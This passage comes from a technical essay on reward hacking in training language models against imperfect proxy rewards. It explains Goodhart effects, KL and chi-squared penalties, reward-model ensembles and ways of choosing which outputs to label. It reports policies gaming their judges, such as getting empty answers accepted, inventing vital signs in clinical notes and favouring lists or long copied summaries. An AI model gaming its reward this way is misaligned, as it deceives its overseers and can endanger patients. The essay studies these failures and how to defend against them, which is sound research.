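The posterior mean would avoid these failures, but designers can't simply decide to use it, because it depends on a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible true rewards before anyone sees a label. In the model, the normal distribution is the correct prior by assumption. Smith and Winkler recommended this kind of Bayesian adjustment as a remedy for the optimizer's curse, and Abram Demski had argued that it beats regressional Goodhart. Demski withdrew that claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019) because the argument assumes that the prior is correct, or at least that one of the hypotheses in it is true. Designers can learn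 from experience to correct an estimate that has often been too high, but they have little experience with extreme values. Optimisation tends to lead to such values, so the choice of action depends heavily on the prior, as an *AISC team report* (2023) from the research programme AI Safety Camp points out.

### Testing the law with a 70B gold model

Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the true reward. They drew 600 responses to each of 1,000 user prompts from a small Qwen model, grouped them into 300 pairs per prompt and used this reward model to pick the better response in each pair. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons.

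They then tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. They tried best-of-N at many values of N up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average gold score at any of them. They also repeated the test with exponential tilts in place of best-of-N. Finally, they fitted four curves to the results, each of the form a + b × f(M). The table gives R², the share of the variation that each curve explains, for exponential tilts. The last column gives the p-value from a test of whether √(log M) and log M predict equally well:

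| Proxy and labels | √(log M) | log M | √M | M | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, exact | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 | 1.000 |
| 0.6B, noisy | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 | 0.708 |
| 1.7B, noisy | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.502 | 1.000 |
| 4B, exact | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 | 0.002 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they are much less decisive about whether √(log M) or log M fits better. With exact labels, the tests favour √(log M) for the two larger proxies but can't separate the two curves for the smallest. With noisy labels, where about a third of the gold model's choices were reversed, log M fits the smallest proxy very slightly better.

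This is unsurprising, because the two curves have almost the same shape over the range tested. A straight line in log M that meets the √(log M) curve at 600 and 300,000 labels stays within about 4% of the total rise between those points. The difference would matter more with many more labels. Another 500-fold increase, to 150 million labels, would add as much gain as the first 500-fold increase if gain is linear in log M, but only about three quarters as much if it is linear in √(log M).

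The factor of 1.4 is a prediction of the simplest form of the law, in which the gain is strictly proportional to √(log M). The fits also include a free constant a, so they don't show that the gain is strictly proportional.

The experiments test the law's dependence on M much more thoroughly than its dependence on K. Drawing 8,192 samples gives a KL divergence of only about 8, which may have limited the improvement from the proxies with the most labels. The researchers also increased M by adding prompts, with 300 pairs for each, so the gains reflect more varied prompts as well as more labels. Collecting the same number of labels on fewer prompts might produce a different curve.

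The experiments also differ from the model, in which all of the gain comes from responses that somebody compared. The test prompts were new, so the proxies had to generalise to responses that nobody had compared. The good fit is evidence that the formula describes the results, but it doesn't show that they arise as the proof describes.

### Where the law may not apply

The square root of the logarithm comes from the normal distribution, whose extreme values are rare. If a few responses were much better than the rest, extra labels would help more. With an exponential distribution of true rewards, the best of M responses improves in proportion to log M, so 500 times as many labels would nearly double the gain. With a Pareto distribution whose tail index is 3, the gain would grow with the cube root of M, so the same increase in labels would multiply it by about eight. If the true rewards were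 grades out of ten, the gain couldn't keep growing, because the grades have a maximum. Aouad and colleagues examined the distributions of gold scores for four test prompts and found that none was exactly normal, because low scores were more spread out than high ones.

The theorem also assumes that the designers choose all the pairs in advance. Choosing each pair based on earlier labels would not raise the ceiling in this model, because a response that nobody has compared is still a random draw from the same distribution, but it could bring the gain closer to the ceiling. With exact labels, a knockout tournament finds the best of M + 1 responses in M comparisons, while comparing every pair covers only about √(2M) responses with the same number of comparisons. Real outputs also resemble one another, so labelling one exploit can reveal a whole class of them. The choice of which outputs to label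 then matters a great deal, and Dandapanthula and colleagues study that choice.

No human labelled anything in these experiments. The noisy labels contained only random mistakes of the Bradley-Terry kind, whereas people also make systematic ones.

### Feedback that is wrong on a few hard cases

*Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) studies systematic mistakes of this kind. On a fraction α of prompts, called hard, one of two answers is truly better, but the feedback prefers the worse one with probability ½ + ε. On the other prompts, the two answers are equally good and the feedback prefers each with probability ½. Such feedback is a proxy, like the verdicts of an AI judge or a hurried labeller. The learner must decide which of two possible worlds it is in, where both have the same hard prompts but opposite correct answers. The scale of the loss from choosing wrongly is γ.

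The main theorem in the latest version is that, whatever the learner does with n labels, its expected loss in at least one of the two worlds is at least

(γ/4) × e^(−nακ), where κ is about 8ε²

Only about αn of the labels fall on hard prompts. The KL divergence between the two worlds' labels on such a prompt, κ, measures how much each of those labels helps to tell the worlds apart.

Gaikwad's theorem guarantees a minimum loss that shrinks exponentially as the number of labels grows, so bringing it down to a target η requires only about ln(γ/(4η))/(8αε²) labels, rather than the exponentially many samples claimed in the abstract. If 1% of prompts are hard and the feedback prefers the worse answer 60% of the time, about 1,100 labels would bring the guaranteed loss down to a tenth of γ. This label count is a minimum, and a practical method may need more. For example, a majority vote needs about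 65 labels on hard prompts to identify the feedback's preferred answer with 95% reliability, which means labelling about 6,500 randomly chosen prompts.

Gaikwad's proposed solution is a "calibration oracle", which flags the hard prompts. With this flag, the learner still needs on the order of 1/(αε²) prompts, which matches the lower bound without it. The two worlds share the same hard prompts, so the lower bound already applies to a learner that can recognise them. The flag reduces the number of prompts that must be labelled, but not the number the learner must draw. In the example, the designers would still draw about 6,500 prompts but label only the roughly 65 that were flagged. At ten minutes per label, labelling would take about 11 hours instead of more than 1,000.

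A flag saves even more labels if nothing else distinguishes hard prompts from easy ones. Without the flag, the learner would have to detect that the feedback favours one answer 50.1% of the time across all prompts, which would take about 680,000 labels for the same reliability.

Besides knowing which prompts are hard, the learner needs to know whether the feedback on them is reversed. Suppose that feedback favours answer A by 60 to 40. A learner that knows the feedback is reversed should choose answer B, while one that trusts it will choose A and become more confident as it collects more labels. A learner that doesn't know whether the feedback is reversed can't find out by collecting more of the same labels. A single correct label on a hard prompt would show whether it is, so a few labels from a reliable physician could help more than any number from the biased source.

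The guaranteed loss is also small when hard prompts are rare. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ can't exceed α, so if 1% of prompts are hard, the average loss that the theorem guarantees is at most 0.0025. Training can make a rare exploit common, but it doesn't change how often users send hard prompts.

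## Limiting how far the policy moves or how much it trusts the proxy

Designers who can't collect enough labels to fix a proxy can still limit the damage its errors do. They can penalise the policy for moving away from the reference policy, or lower the proxy reward where they have reason to doubt it. Most of these methods run without new labels, but nearly all have a setting, such as the size of a penalty, that is hard to choose well without some.

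### What a KL penalty leaves open

KL divergence is an average over the new policy's outputs, so a huge change adds little if it affects few of them. Suppose one note in a million contains an exploit and training raises this to one in a hundred. The exploit is now 10,000 times as common, but the KL divergence is 0.01 × ln 10,000 + 0.99 × ln 0.99, or about 0.08. In the three-answer example, the KL divergence was 0.28 when the policy's true reward peaked.

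How much such a change raises the average proxy grade depends on how far the proxy overrates the exploit. If grades run from 0 to 10, changing 1% of the notes can raise the average by at most 0.1. If grades have no upper limit, an exploit that scores 1,000 points too high on the same 1% of notes raises the average by 10.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target expected proxy reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy exceeds the target and stays within the limit. A distribution is heavy-tailed if, for every positive t, the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than e^(−tx).

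The proof constructs the policy by choosing a high threshold t and raising the total probability of outputs that score above t to c/t, for some constant c. These outputs score more than t, so they add at least about c to the average proxy reward. The KL divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which that probability increased. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t rises.

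For example, let the proxy's error exceed t with probability 1/t³, and let c be 10:

| Error above | Share of outputs before | Share after | Rise in average proxy reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 15 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 |

Kwa and colleagues also proved that the average of a light-tailed quantity can barely change when the KL divergence is close to zero. So if the true reward is light-tailed and only the error is heavy-tailed, the policy's proxy reward can be arbitrarily high while its true reward stays close to the reference policy's level. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. The exponential-tilt formula does not apply in this case, because the average of e^(βr) under the reference policy is infinite and the penalised objective has no maximum.

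The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training won't necessarily find them. An algorithm that learns from sampled outputs can't reinforce an output it never samples, and some of these outputs have a probability of one in a billion. Still, Kwa and colleagues expect problems if designers cap the KL divergence at a fixed value. A policy can then raise its proxy reward by making its rare exploits more extreme, which adds very little divergence, so training puts little pressure on it to use the rest of the allowed divergence for better answers.

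The light-tailed case can turn out much better. Weakening the KL penalty raises true reward without limit if the true reward has no upper limit and the true reward and the error are both light-tailed and independent of each other. Without independence, this can fail even when the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward follows a standard normal distribution. The proxy is exact for outputs more than one standard deviation from the mean, and has a normal error with a standard deviation of two for the rest. As we select for higher proxy scores, the average true reward of the selected outputs goes back to zero, because the highest scores come from mediocre outputs with large errors.

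They also tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. They used Starling 7B, an open reward model, to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, and the scores were roughly normal. Starling's scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. A direct search for high-scoring strings found one that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model's own text. But the string was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.4, and the average score would rise by only about 0.02.

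If reward models are usually light-tailed, something else must explain the falls in true reward that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and true reward are not independent, since the features a reward model overrates are often found in bad answers. A KL penalty gives no general guarantee in that case either, so they conclude that the penalty alone can't explain why training on human feedback has worked as well as it has.

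Designers can rule out the unlimited case by capping the proxy's scores. But when the true reward is itself heavy-tailed, a cap erases real differences between extreme outcomes. A trading agent with capped rewards, for instance, may receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one. A capped proxy can also still mislead training, as in the three-answer example, where scores never exceed 2.

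*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) derives an exact formula for the true reward lost by training on the proxy instead of the true reward. This loss levels off if true rewards are bounded, although the paper describes it as growing exponentially with the proxy's error and with β. The formula's factor e^(β × error) does grow that way. In the three-answer example, the loss is 0.12 at β = 1.5, 1.03 at β = 4 and 1.78 at β = 6, and it can never exceed 2.

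Monteiro Paes and colleagues also compared optimisation methods on summarisation and safety tasks. Best-of-N came close to the highest reward mathematically possible at each KL divergence. Three training methods, including DPO, fell well short, so part of their KL divergence came from changes that did not increase the reward.

### Penalising rare outputs more heavily

Chi-squared divergence is the average of π(y)/π₀(y) over the new policy's outputs, minus one. Because it uses this ratio instead of its logarithm, as KL divergence does, it reacts far more strongly to rare outputs. When an exploit's probability rises from one in a million to one in a hundred, the KL divergence is 0.08 and the chi-squared divergence is about 100.

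*Correlated Proxies* uses this divergence, written χ², in its guarantee. Let ρ be the correlation between the proxy and true rewards on the reference policy's behaviour, and σ the standard deviation of each reward there. With both gains measured from the reference policy,

(gain in true reward)/σ_true ≥ (1/ρ) × [(gain in proxy reward)/σ_proxy − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)]

In the three-answer example, ρ is 0.83 and both standard deviations are 0.52. At β = 1.5, χ² is 0.70. The formula guarantees that true reward rises by at least 0.17, and it actually rises by 0.21. At β = 4, χ² is 26.5. The formula now allows true reward to fall by up to 0.57, and it actually falls by 0.53.

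Since the right-hand side contains nothing about the new policy's true reward, designers can maximise it directly. Dropping the constants leaves

average proxy reward − λ × √χ², where λ = σ_proxy × √(1 − ρ²)

For the three-answer example, the best policy under this objective gives no poor answers, 94.4% good ones and 5.6% exploits. Its true reward is 0.89, while a KL penalty achieves at most 0.69 at any β. The factor that multiplies each output's probability grows linearly with its proxy reward instead of exponentially, so the policy can eliminate poor answers before exploits become common.

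This calculation uses the correct value of ρ, but designers would have to estimate it from labels. We saw that a random sample of 48 labeled outputs from the reference policy has a 62% chance of containing no exploit. If there is none, the proxy would match the true reward perfectly on the sample, so the estimate of ρ would be 1 and λ would be zero. Without a penalty, training would produce only exploits.

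*Correlated Proxies* also applies the penalty to visit counts, whereas the usual KL penalty compares the probabilities of actions in each state. The two are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one response. For an agent that acts many times, small changes in its actions can add up. In the diabetes simulation, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time had nearly the same action probabilities as the reference policy but took the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. *Correlated Proxies* proves that, in general, almost none of the possible penalties on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement.

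Visit counts are hard to compute, so the researchers trained a second network to tell the new policy's behaviour from the reference policy's, and used its output to estimate the ratio between them. They tested five environments. One was a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato looks watered. The table shows median true reward over five runs, in thousands for traffic and glucose:

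| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on visit counts | Chi-squared on visit counts | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| COVID restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
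| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

Every penalty prevented the collapse seen without one. Switching from actions to visit counts helped most for glucose, where the usual KL penalty did not improve on the reference policy. Then switching from KL to chi-squared added little for glucose but a lot on the tomato grid. In the traffic and COVID simulations, each switch brought a small gain of about the same size. For the chatbot, chi-squared's advantage of 0.13 is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. In the COVID simulation, all the penalised policies scored much closer to the reference policy than to the policy trained on the true reward.

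These figures are for the best penalty size in each case, which the researchers found by trying several and measuring the true reward. Designers with few labels could not search as thoroughly. Chi-squared penalties on visit counts worked over a wider range of sizes, so a poor choice does less harm. There is no figure for training the chatbot on the true reward because the researchers found that strong optimisation could exploit their gold reward model too.

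### Training against the worst true reward that fits

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same correlation but use a stricter objective. Many different true rewards would have a correlation of ρ with a given proxy, and their method looks for the policy with the best worst-case performance across all of them.

The worst case has a simple formula. Rescale the proxy and true rewards so that each has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one on the reference policy's behaviour. Every candidate for the true reward is then ρ times the proxy plus √(1 − ρ²) times some other quantity that is uncorrelated with the proxy. If the policy's average proxy reward has risen by g, the part of its shift that accounts for this contributes g² to χ². The remaining χ² − g² has no effect on the proxy reward. In the worst case,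 the unknown quantity falls as steeply as possible along that remainder, so

worst-case gain in true reward = ρ × g − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − g²)

This formula penalises only the part of the shift that doesn't raise the proxy reward, while the one in *Correlated Proxies* penalises the whole shift. In the three-answer example at β = 1.5, it gives 0.21 after converting back to points, which equals the actual gain because the error on the exploit happens to be as harmful as the correlation allows. Maximising the worst case produces 96.1% good answers and 3.9% exploits, for a true reward of 0.92. Like the chi-squared penalty, the method needs ρ and would produce only exploits if the designers estimated ρ as 1.

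Liu and colleagues tested the method in the same five kinds of environment. Its worst-case returns were better than those of the chi-squared method, but its actual true reward was only competitive. The better worst-case returns are less surprising because the policies were trained to maximise them. The worst-case measure also excluded any behaviour that the reference policy never showed, because the correlation places no limit on how bad such behaviour could be. Training the ratio-estimating network more thoroughly also improved the chi-squared method and made its policies enter unfamiliar situations less often, so some of the benefit came from better estimation.

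Liu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a principled way to choose ρ. They tried several values and kept the one that gave the best worst-case return. The chosen ρ ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. A low ρ makes the policy cautious, and the policy has to prepare for every reward with a given correlation, which can include implausible ones. Their second version therefore considers only weighted sums of known features, such as commute time and acceleration. It did better when the features were correct, but its advantage shrank when the true reward included a feature that was missing in training.

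### Ensembles of reward models

Another way to detect unreliable scores is to train several reward models on the same labels and see where they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining k models:

- the mean of their scores
- the lowest of their scores
- the mean minus λ times the variance of their scores

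Suppose five reward models all give the good answer a score of 1, while four of them give an exploit 2 and the fifth gives it −1. The exploit's mean score is 1.4, so it beats the good answer on the mean. Its lowest score is −1. Its variance is 1.44, so with λ = 0.5 the third method gives it 1.4 − 0.5 × 1.44 = 0.68. The good answer scores 1 under both cautious methods, so both rank it above the exploit.

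Coste and colleagues used a seven-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and five much smaller reward models, differing only in their random seeds, as proxies. In some tests they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human labellers. With best-of-N, they saw no overoptimisation under either cautious method of combining the proxies' scores, even at N = 12,500. Averaging the scores did lead to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy. Compared with a single reward model, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones.

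Reinforcement learning was a harder test for the ensembles. The cautious methods reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only with a small KL penalty, weighted at 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to prevent overoptimisation, and a penalty that large noticeably lowered the final score. The ensemble therefore let the policy move further before the proxy's errors caused overoptimisation.

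Running several reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) used one model with three output layers instead of three separate models and reached a similar gold score. However, the three outputs share almost the whole network, and models that share more are more likely to make the same mistakes.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and built five reward models on each. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary held-out comparisons. But when two reward models built on different language models each chose the best of 16 outputs, they disagreed more than half the time. Reward models built on the same language model agreed more, including on outputs that the other reward models scored much lower.

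An ensemble of reward models built on five different language models worked better than an ensemble built on one. When the largest reward models tested chose among summaries of Reddit posts, the more varied ensemble's choices beat the reference policy's summaries 90% of the time, as judged by a still larger reward model. The figure was 87.3% for the ensemble built on one language model and 85.3% for a single reward model.

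Even the more varied ensembles shared some errors. In one set of labelled data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses were lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, roughly half the policy's answers were lists. On another task, summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the source. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a policy to be factual, its summaries became short and left out numbers, since a summary that states little can contain few errors. The reward models all scored these outputs highly, so comparing their scores did not reveal the errors.

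They suggest that disagreement within an ensemble is a good guide to uncertainty close to the labelled outputs, but that far from them all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Monteiro Paes and colleagues find a matching theoretical result. As an ensemble grows, a policy trained on its mean score earns a true reward closer to that of a policy trained on the average of all such models. If the models' errors average out to zero, this limit equals the result of training on the true reward. If the models share a bias, adding more of them makes the policy follow the bias more exactly.

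Coste and colleagues' results may be more optimistic than these partly because of the labels. Coste and colleagues used a gold reward model to produce all their labels, and the noise they added was random. Eisenstein and colleagues trained two of their three sets of reward models on human comparisons, which are likely to contain systematic preferences for features such as length. A second judge, which had not been trained on those comparisons, also detected more reward hacking than the larger reward model did.

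### Discounting uncertain rewards

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides an action's estimated value by a number that grows with two kinds of disagreement. One is between several estimates of the action's long-term value, and the other is between annotators who score it:

adjusted value = average estimated value / (1 + λ × (a × disagreement between estimates + b × disagreement between annotators))

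The weights a and b set how much each kind counts. One advantage of dividing over subtracting is that uncertainty alone never makes a promising action's value negative. But when values are already negative, dividing makes uncertain actions look better instead of worse. For example, an action worth −10 with a divisor of 2 gets an adjusted value of −5. Designers would have to shift the scale first in an environment like the traffic simulation, where every reward in the table above is negative.

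Singha tested the method on small grids containing traps that gave a tempting reward. On a ten-by-ten grid, a standard agent entered traps about 4,290 times in its last 100 episodes, while the discounting agent entered them 274 times, or 93.6% fewer. The discounting agent's average reward was only 1.2, although reaching the goal earned a reward of 10, which suggests that it seldom reached the goal. Singha also simulated the three annotators. The method assumes that the proxy's error is small wherever disagreement is small, but this assumption fails when errors are shared, as they were in Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles.

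### Hedging when selecting outputs

With best-of-N, designers can limit optimisation without retraining anything. They can reduce N, or they can select less greedily. Soft best-of-N draws N outputs and picks output i with probability

e^(λ × r(i)) / (sum of e^(λ × r(j)) over all N outputs)

Soft best-of-N chooses at random when λ = 0 and approaches ordinary best-of-N as λ grows. In the three-answer example, ordinary best-of-64 has a 47% chance of drawing at least one exploit and always selects one when that happens, so its average true reward is 0.05. Soft best-of-64 reaches about 0.70 with a well-chosen λ. Ordinary best-of-5 does better, at 0.87, because it seldom draws an exploit.

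*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* presents HedgeTune, an algorithm for finding the best setting. It takes a sample of outputs with both proxy and true scores, and replaces each proxy score with its percentile. For soft best-of-N, it then looks for the λ at which true reward and proxy percentile have zero covariance among the selected outputs. At that point, selecting slightly more or less greedily makes no difference to the average true reward. The algorithm can also choose N for ordinary best-of-N, or the average number of samples for a variant that draws a random number of samples each time. That variant closely approximates an exponential tilt, so designers can try different amounts of optimisation pressure without training a new policy for each.

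In one test, the researchers generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the proxy equal to the true reward except among the top-scoring responses, where they reversed the relationship. When they reversed it for the top 5%, tuned soft best-of-N beat ordinary best-of-N by about 10% from roughly N = 50 onwards. A second test used proxies trained on a gold model's preferences, with 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Tuning λ found the peak when true reward rose and then fell. When the proxy was misleading from the start, the best λ was zero, which returns the reference policy's outputs.

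The tuning needs true rewards, but only once. In the second test, the gold model had scored every response, so the results don't show how well the method would work with a few dozen labels from a physician. A random sample would include few outputs from the top percentiles, which matter most when N is large, so labels would be scarcest there.

### Good outputs that are also new

All these methods hold the policy back from unfamiliar outputs, including some that are better than anything the reference policy usually produces. Eisenstein and colleagues note this drawback in KL penalties, since designers want the policy to move away from the reference when they can be confident of an improvement. Coste and colleagues warn that using the lowest score in an ensemble can be too cautious.

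Suppose one clinical note in 1,000 warns of a dangerous drug interaction, and the AI judge correctly scores such notes two points higher than the rest. Training that raises their share to 50% produces a chi-squared divergence of about 249. If ρ is 0.9 and the judge's scores have a standard deviation of one point, the guarantee in *Correlated Proxies* requires proxy reward to rise by more than 6.9 standard deviations, but it rises by only about one. A designer who relied on the guarantee would reject the new policy, just as they would reject one that invented blood-pressure readings.

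Labels can widen the region in which designers trust the proxy. A physician could grade a sample of notes from the new policy, about half of which would contain a warning. If the grades confirm that the warnings help, the designers can make this policy the new reference and measure later changes from it. Raising the share of notes with warnings from 50% to 90% then produces a chi-squared divergence of only 0.64. If ρ is still 0.9, the guarantee requires a gain of 0.35 standard deviations, and the actual gain is 0.57.

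Ensembles can benefit in the same way. Training the reward models on comparisons of notes with and without warnings should bring their scores for the warnings closer together, which reduces the penalty for disagreement. If the warnings turned out to be false alarms, the same labels would lower the scores instead.

But the labels have to cover the new kind of output. If the physician graded 48 random notes from the original model, the chance that at least one contained a warning would be about 5%.

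## Choosing which outputs to label

Suppose the designers in the three-answer example can label only eight answers before training. If they label answers from the reference policy, 1% of which are exploits, they have about an 8% chance of seeing an exploit, and the labels will probably only confirm that the proxy is right about ordinary answers. They could instead optimise a trial policy against the uncorrected proxy at β = 4. Exploits make up 52% of that policy's answers, so labelling eight of them would give the designers a more than 99% chance of seeing at least one exploit.

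### Label, recalibrate, then optimise

Dandapanthula and colleagues study a procedure with three steps:

1. Draw n outputs from some distribution ρ and label them.
2. Use the labels to correct the proxy.
3. Optimise the reference policy against the corrected proxy.

The theory concerns the choice of ρ. It applies to any method of correction in the second step, such as retraining a reward model or rewriting an AI judge's rubric.

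They measure the result by its regret. Here the objective is average true reward minus the KL penalty, and regret is the shortfall compared with a policy trained directly on the true reward. Their first theorem is

regret ≤ (β/2) × coverage factor × recalibration error

The recalibration error is the variance, over outputs drawn from ρ, of the difference between the true reward and the corrected proxy. It is a variance because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the optimised policy. The coverage factor measures how badly ρ under-represents the outputs that optimisation might produce. Its definition uses a reward that changes gradually from the corrected proxy to the true reward, with a policy optimised against the reward at each stage. The coverage factor is the largest ratio of any output's probability under any of these policies to its probability under ρ.

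The first step of the proof is to show that the regret equals β times a weighted sum of the error's variance under each of these policies, where the weights add up to a half. Each variance is at most the coverage factor times the variance under ρ, by the same change of measure that we used for held-out accuracy.

In the three-answer example at β = 4, before any correction, the error's variance is 0.09 under the reference policy and the coverage factor is 52. Under the policy optimised against the proxy, the variance is 2.25 and the coverage factor is 2.1. The bound is about 9 in both cases, and the actual regret is 1.4. The error is large on the optimised policy's answers, so labelling a few of them will reveal it and let the designers correct it. Eight labels on the reference policy's answers will usually reveal no error, and the small variance that remains is still multiplied by 52.

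### The envelope distribution

Calculating the coverage factor requires knowing the true reward, so Dandapanthula and colleagues instead consider a class of rewards that might be the true one and look for the ρ that minimises the worst-case coverage factor over that class. For each output y, let m(y) be the highest probability that optimising against any reward in the class would give y. The worst-case coverage factor is then the largest value of m(y)/ρ(y) over all outputs.

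The best choice of ρ is proportional to m:

ρ*(y) = m(y) / Z, where Z is the sum of m(y) over all outputs

They call ρ* the envelope distribution. It makes the ratio m(y)/ρ(y) equal to Z for every output. Any other distribution must give some output less probability than ρ* does, which makes the ratio for that output greater than Z. The information theorist Yuri Shtarkov published the same result in 1987, in work on data compression.

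For the class, they use all rewards that are close enough to the proxy. The difference from the proxy must have a standard deviation of at most M over the outputs of the policy optimised against it, and it must not vary by more than S between any two outputs. If that policy gives y a probability of p, then

m(y) = p / (p + (1 − p) × e^(−βσ)), where σ is the smaller of S and M/√(p(1 − p))

The reward in the class that favours y most is the proxy with σ added to the score of y alone. The formula multiplies p by a weight between 1 and e^(βS), and rarer outputs get larger weights. So the envelope is the proxy-optimised policy with its rare outputs made more common. The designers can calculate the weights from that policy's probabilities without any labels.

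In the three-answer example at β = 4, the smallest class that contains the true reward has M = 1.5 and S = 3. The envelope then gives each answer a probability of about a third. Eight draws from the envelope have a 96% chance of including an exploit, slightly less than eight draws from the optimised policy. They also have a 96% chance of including a poor answer, compared with 7% under the optimised policy. This would matter if the proxy had underrated the poor answers, because optimisation would have made them rare and hidden the error.

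The guarantee assumes that the true reward and the corrected proxy both belong to the class, which designers usually can't check. Dandapanthula and colleagues suggest setting M near the typical size of the proxy's error on the optimised policy's outputs, but estimating that size also requires labels. The envelope minimises only the coverage factor, but the recalibration error also depends on ρ, so another distribution could lead to lower regret in a particular case.

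Designers can sample from the envelope in two ways. The first is rejection sampling, in which they draw an output from the proxy-optimised policy and keep it with a probability equal to its weight divided by e^(βS). The second is to add a bonus of (1/β) × ln(weight) to the proxy reward and optimise the reference policy against the total. The exponential tilt turns this bonus into multiplication by the weight, so the optimised policy is the envelope.

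Both methods need an extra training run against the uncorrected proxy, which takes computing time but no labels. Rejection sampling can also be extremely slow. In one simulation with only five possible outputs, it would have needed about 240,000 draws for each one it kept. The bonus method recovered the envelope almost exactly in small simulations, but Dandapanthula and colleagues have not yet demonstrated it at the scale of a language model.

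### How many labels rare errors need

Suppose there is one good output and K bad ones that the proxy overrates, and the bad ones have total probability ε under the reference policy. Suppose also that a label corrects the proxy only on the labeled output, so the designers have to find all K bad outputs.

This is the coupon collector's problem, named after the task of completing a set of coupons that arrive at random. If every draw produces one of the K bad outputs, all equally likely, completing the set takes about K × ln K draws, because the last few take a long time to turn up. Only a fraction ε of the reference policy's outputs are bad, so completing the set from that policy takes about (K × ln K)/ε draws. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that the envelope needs on the order of K log K labels if optimisation pressure is high enough, and that no other distribution can improve on that order,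 including one that produces only bad outputs.

With 100 bad outputs and ε at 1%, it takes an average of about 520 draws from a nearly uniform envelope, compared with 52,000 from the reference policy. At ten minutes a label, a physician would need 87 hours to label the draws from the envelope and about 8,600 hours to label those from the reference policy.

One label can reveal a whole class of similar errors, so K is often better understood as the number of kinds of error. If there is only one kind and it makes up 1% of outputs, finding an example takes an average of 100 draws from the reference policy and about two from the envelope.

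The envelope is less efficient when there are harmless rare outputs, because it makes those more probable too. Dandapanthula and colleagues simulated four bad outputs that the proxy overrated by different amounts. Removing over 90% of the regret took 16 labels from the envelope when there was one good output and 64 when there were 13. A language model has an enormous number of harmless rare outputs, so an envelope that strongly favoured rare text would use most of the labels on them.

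The theory also assumes that training will find every error, however rare, but real training can't reinforce outputs it never samples. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested which errors a policy exploits first. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems, using AI judges that wrongly accepted some empty answers, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". For each such pattern, they multiplied how often the starting policy produced it by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where the policy exploited the judge, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest product, but in only six of them was this also the pattern the judge accepted most often.

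Within 300 training steps, the policy in those runs exploited no pattern that initially earned fewer than about two rewards per 256 responses. It produced these patterns so rarely on its own that Lyu and colleagues had to add them to its earlier training data. Designers could use the same calculation to decide which suspected errors to label first, since counting how often the policy produces a pattern takes little effort. However, they would need a list of possible errors to start from, and an error with a low product could still become a problem later. In several runs, a second pattern overtook the first because the judge accepted it more often.

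### Clinical notes with invented vital signs

For their main experiment, Dandapanthula and colleagues used Qwen3-4B to write notes from recorded appointments and Qwen3-8B as the judge. The judge gave up to two points for each of nine elements of a complete note, including vital signs. In one appointment, the doctor said only that the patient's vital signs looked completely normal. The note listed a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72 and several other invented figures, and the judge gave it full marks.

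No physicians took part. A larger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, supplied the true reward by rating each note's quality from 0 to 1 and counting invented vital signs. Another model rewrote the judge's rubric after seeing eight labelled notes, drawn either from the reference policy or from the envelope. The researchers then trained the note-writing model against each corrected judge, with three repeats. The table shows the results after 128 training updates:

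| | Before training | Labels from the reference policy | Labels from the envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, rated by GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.651 | 0.563 | 0.658 |
| Notes with three or more invented vital signs | 1.6% | 19.8% | 1.0% |
| Completeness, scored by the original judge | 0.830 | 0.875 | 0.852 |

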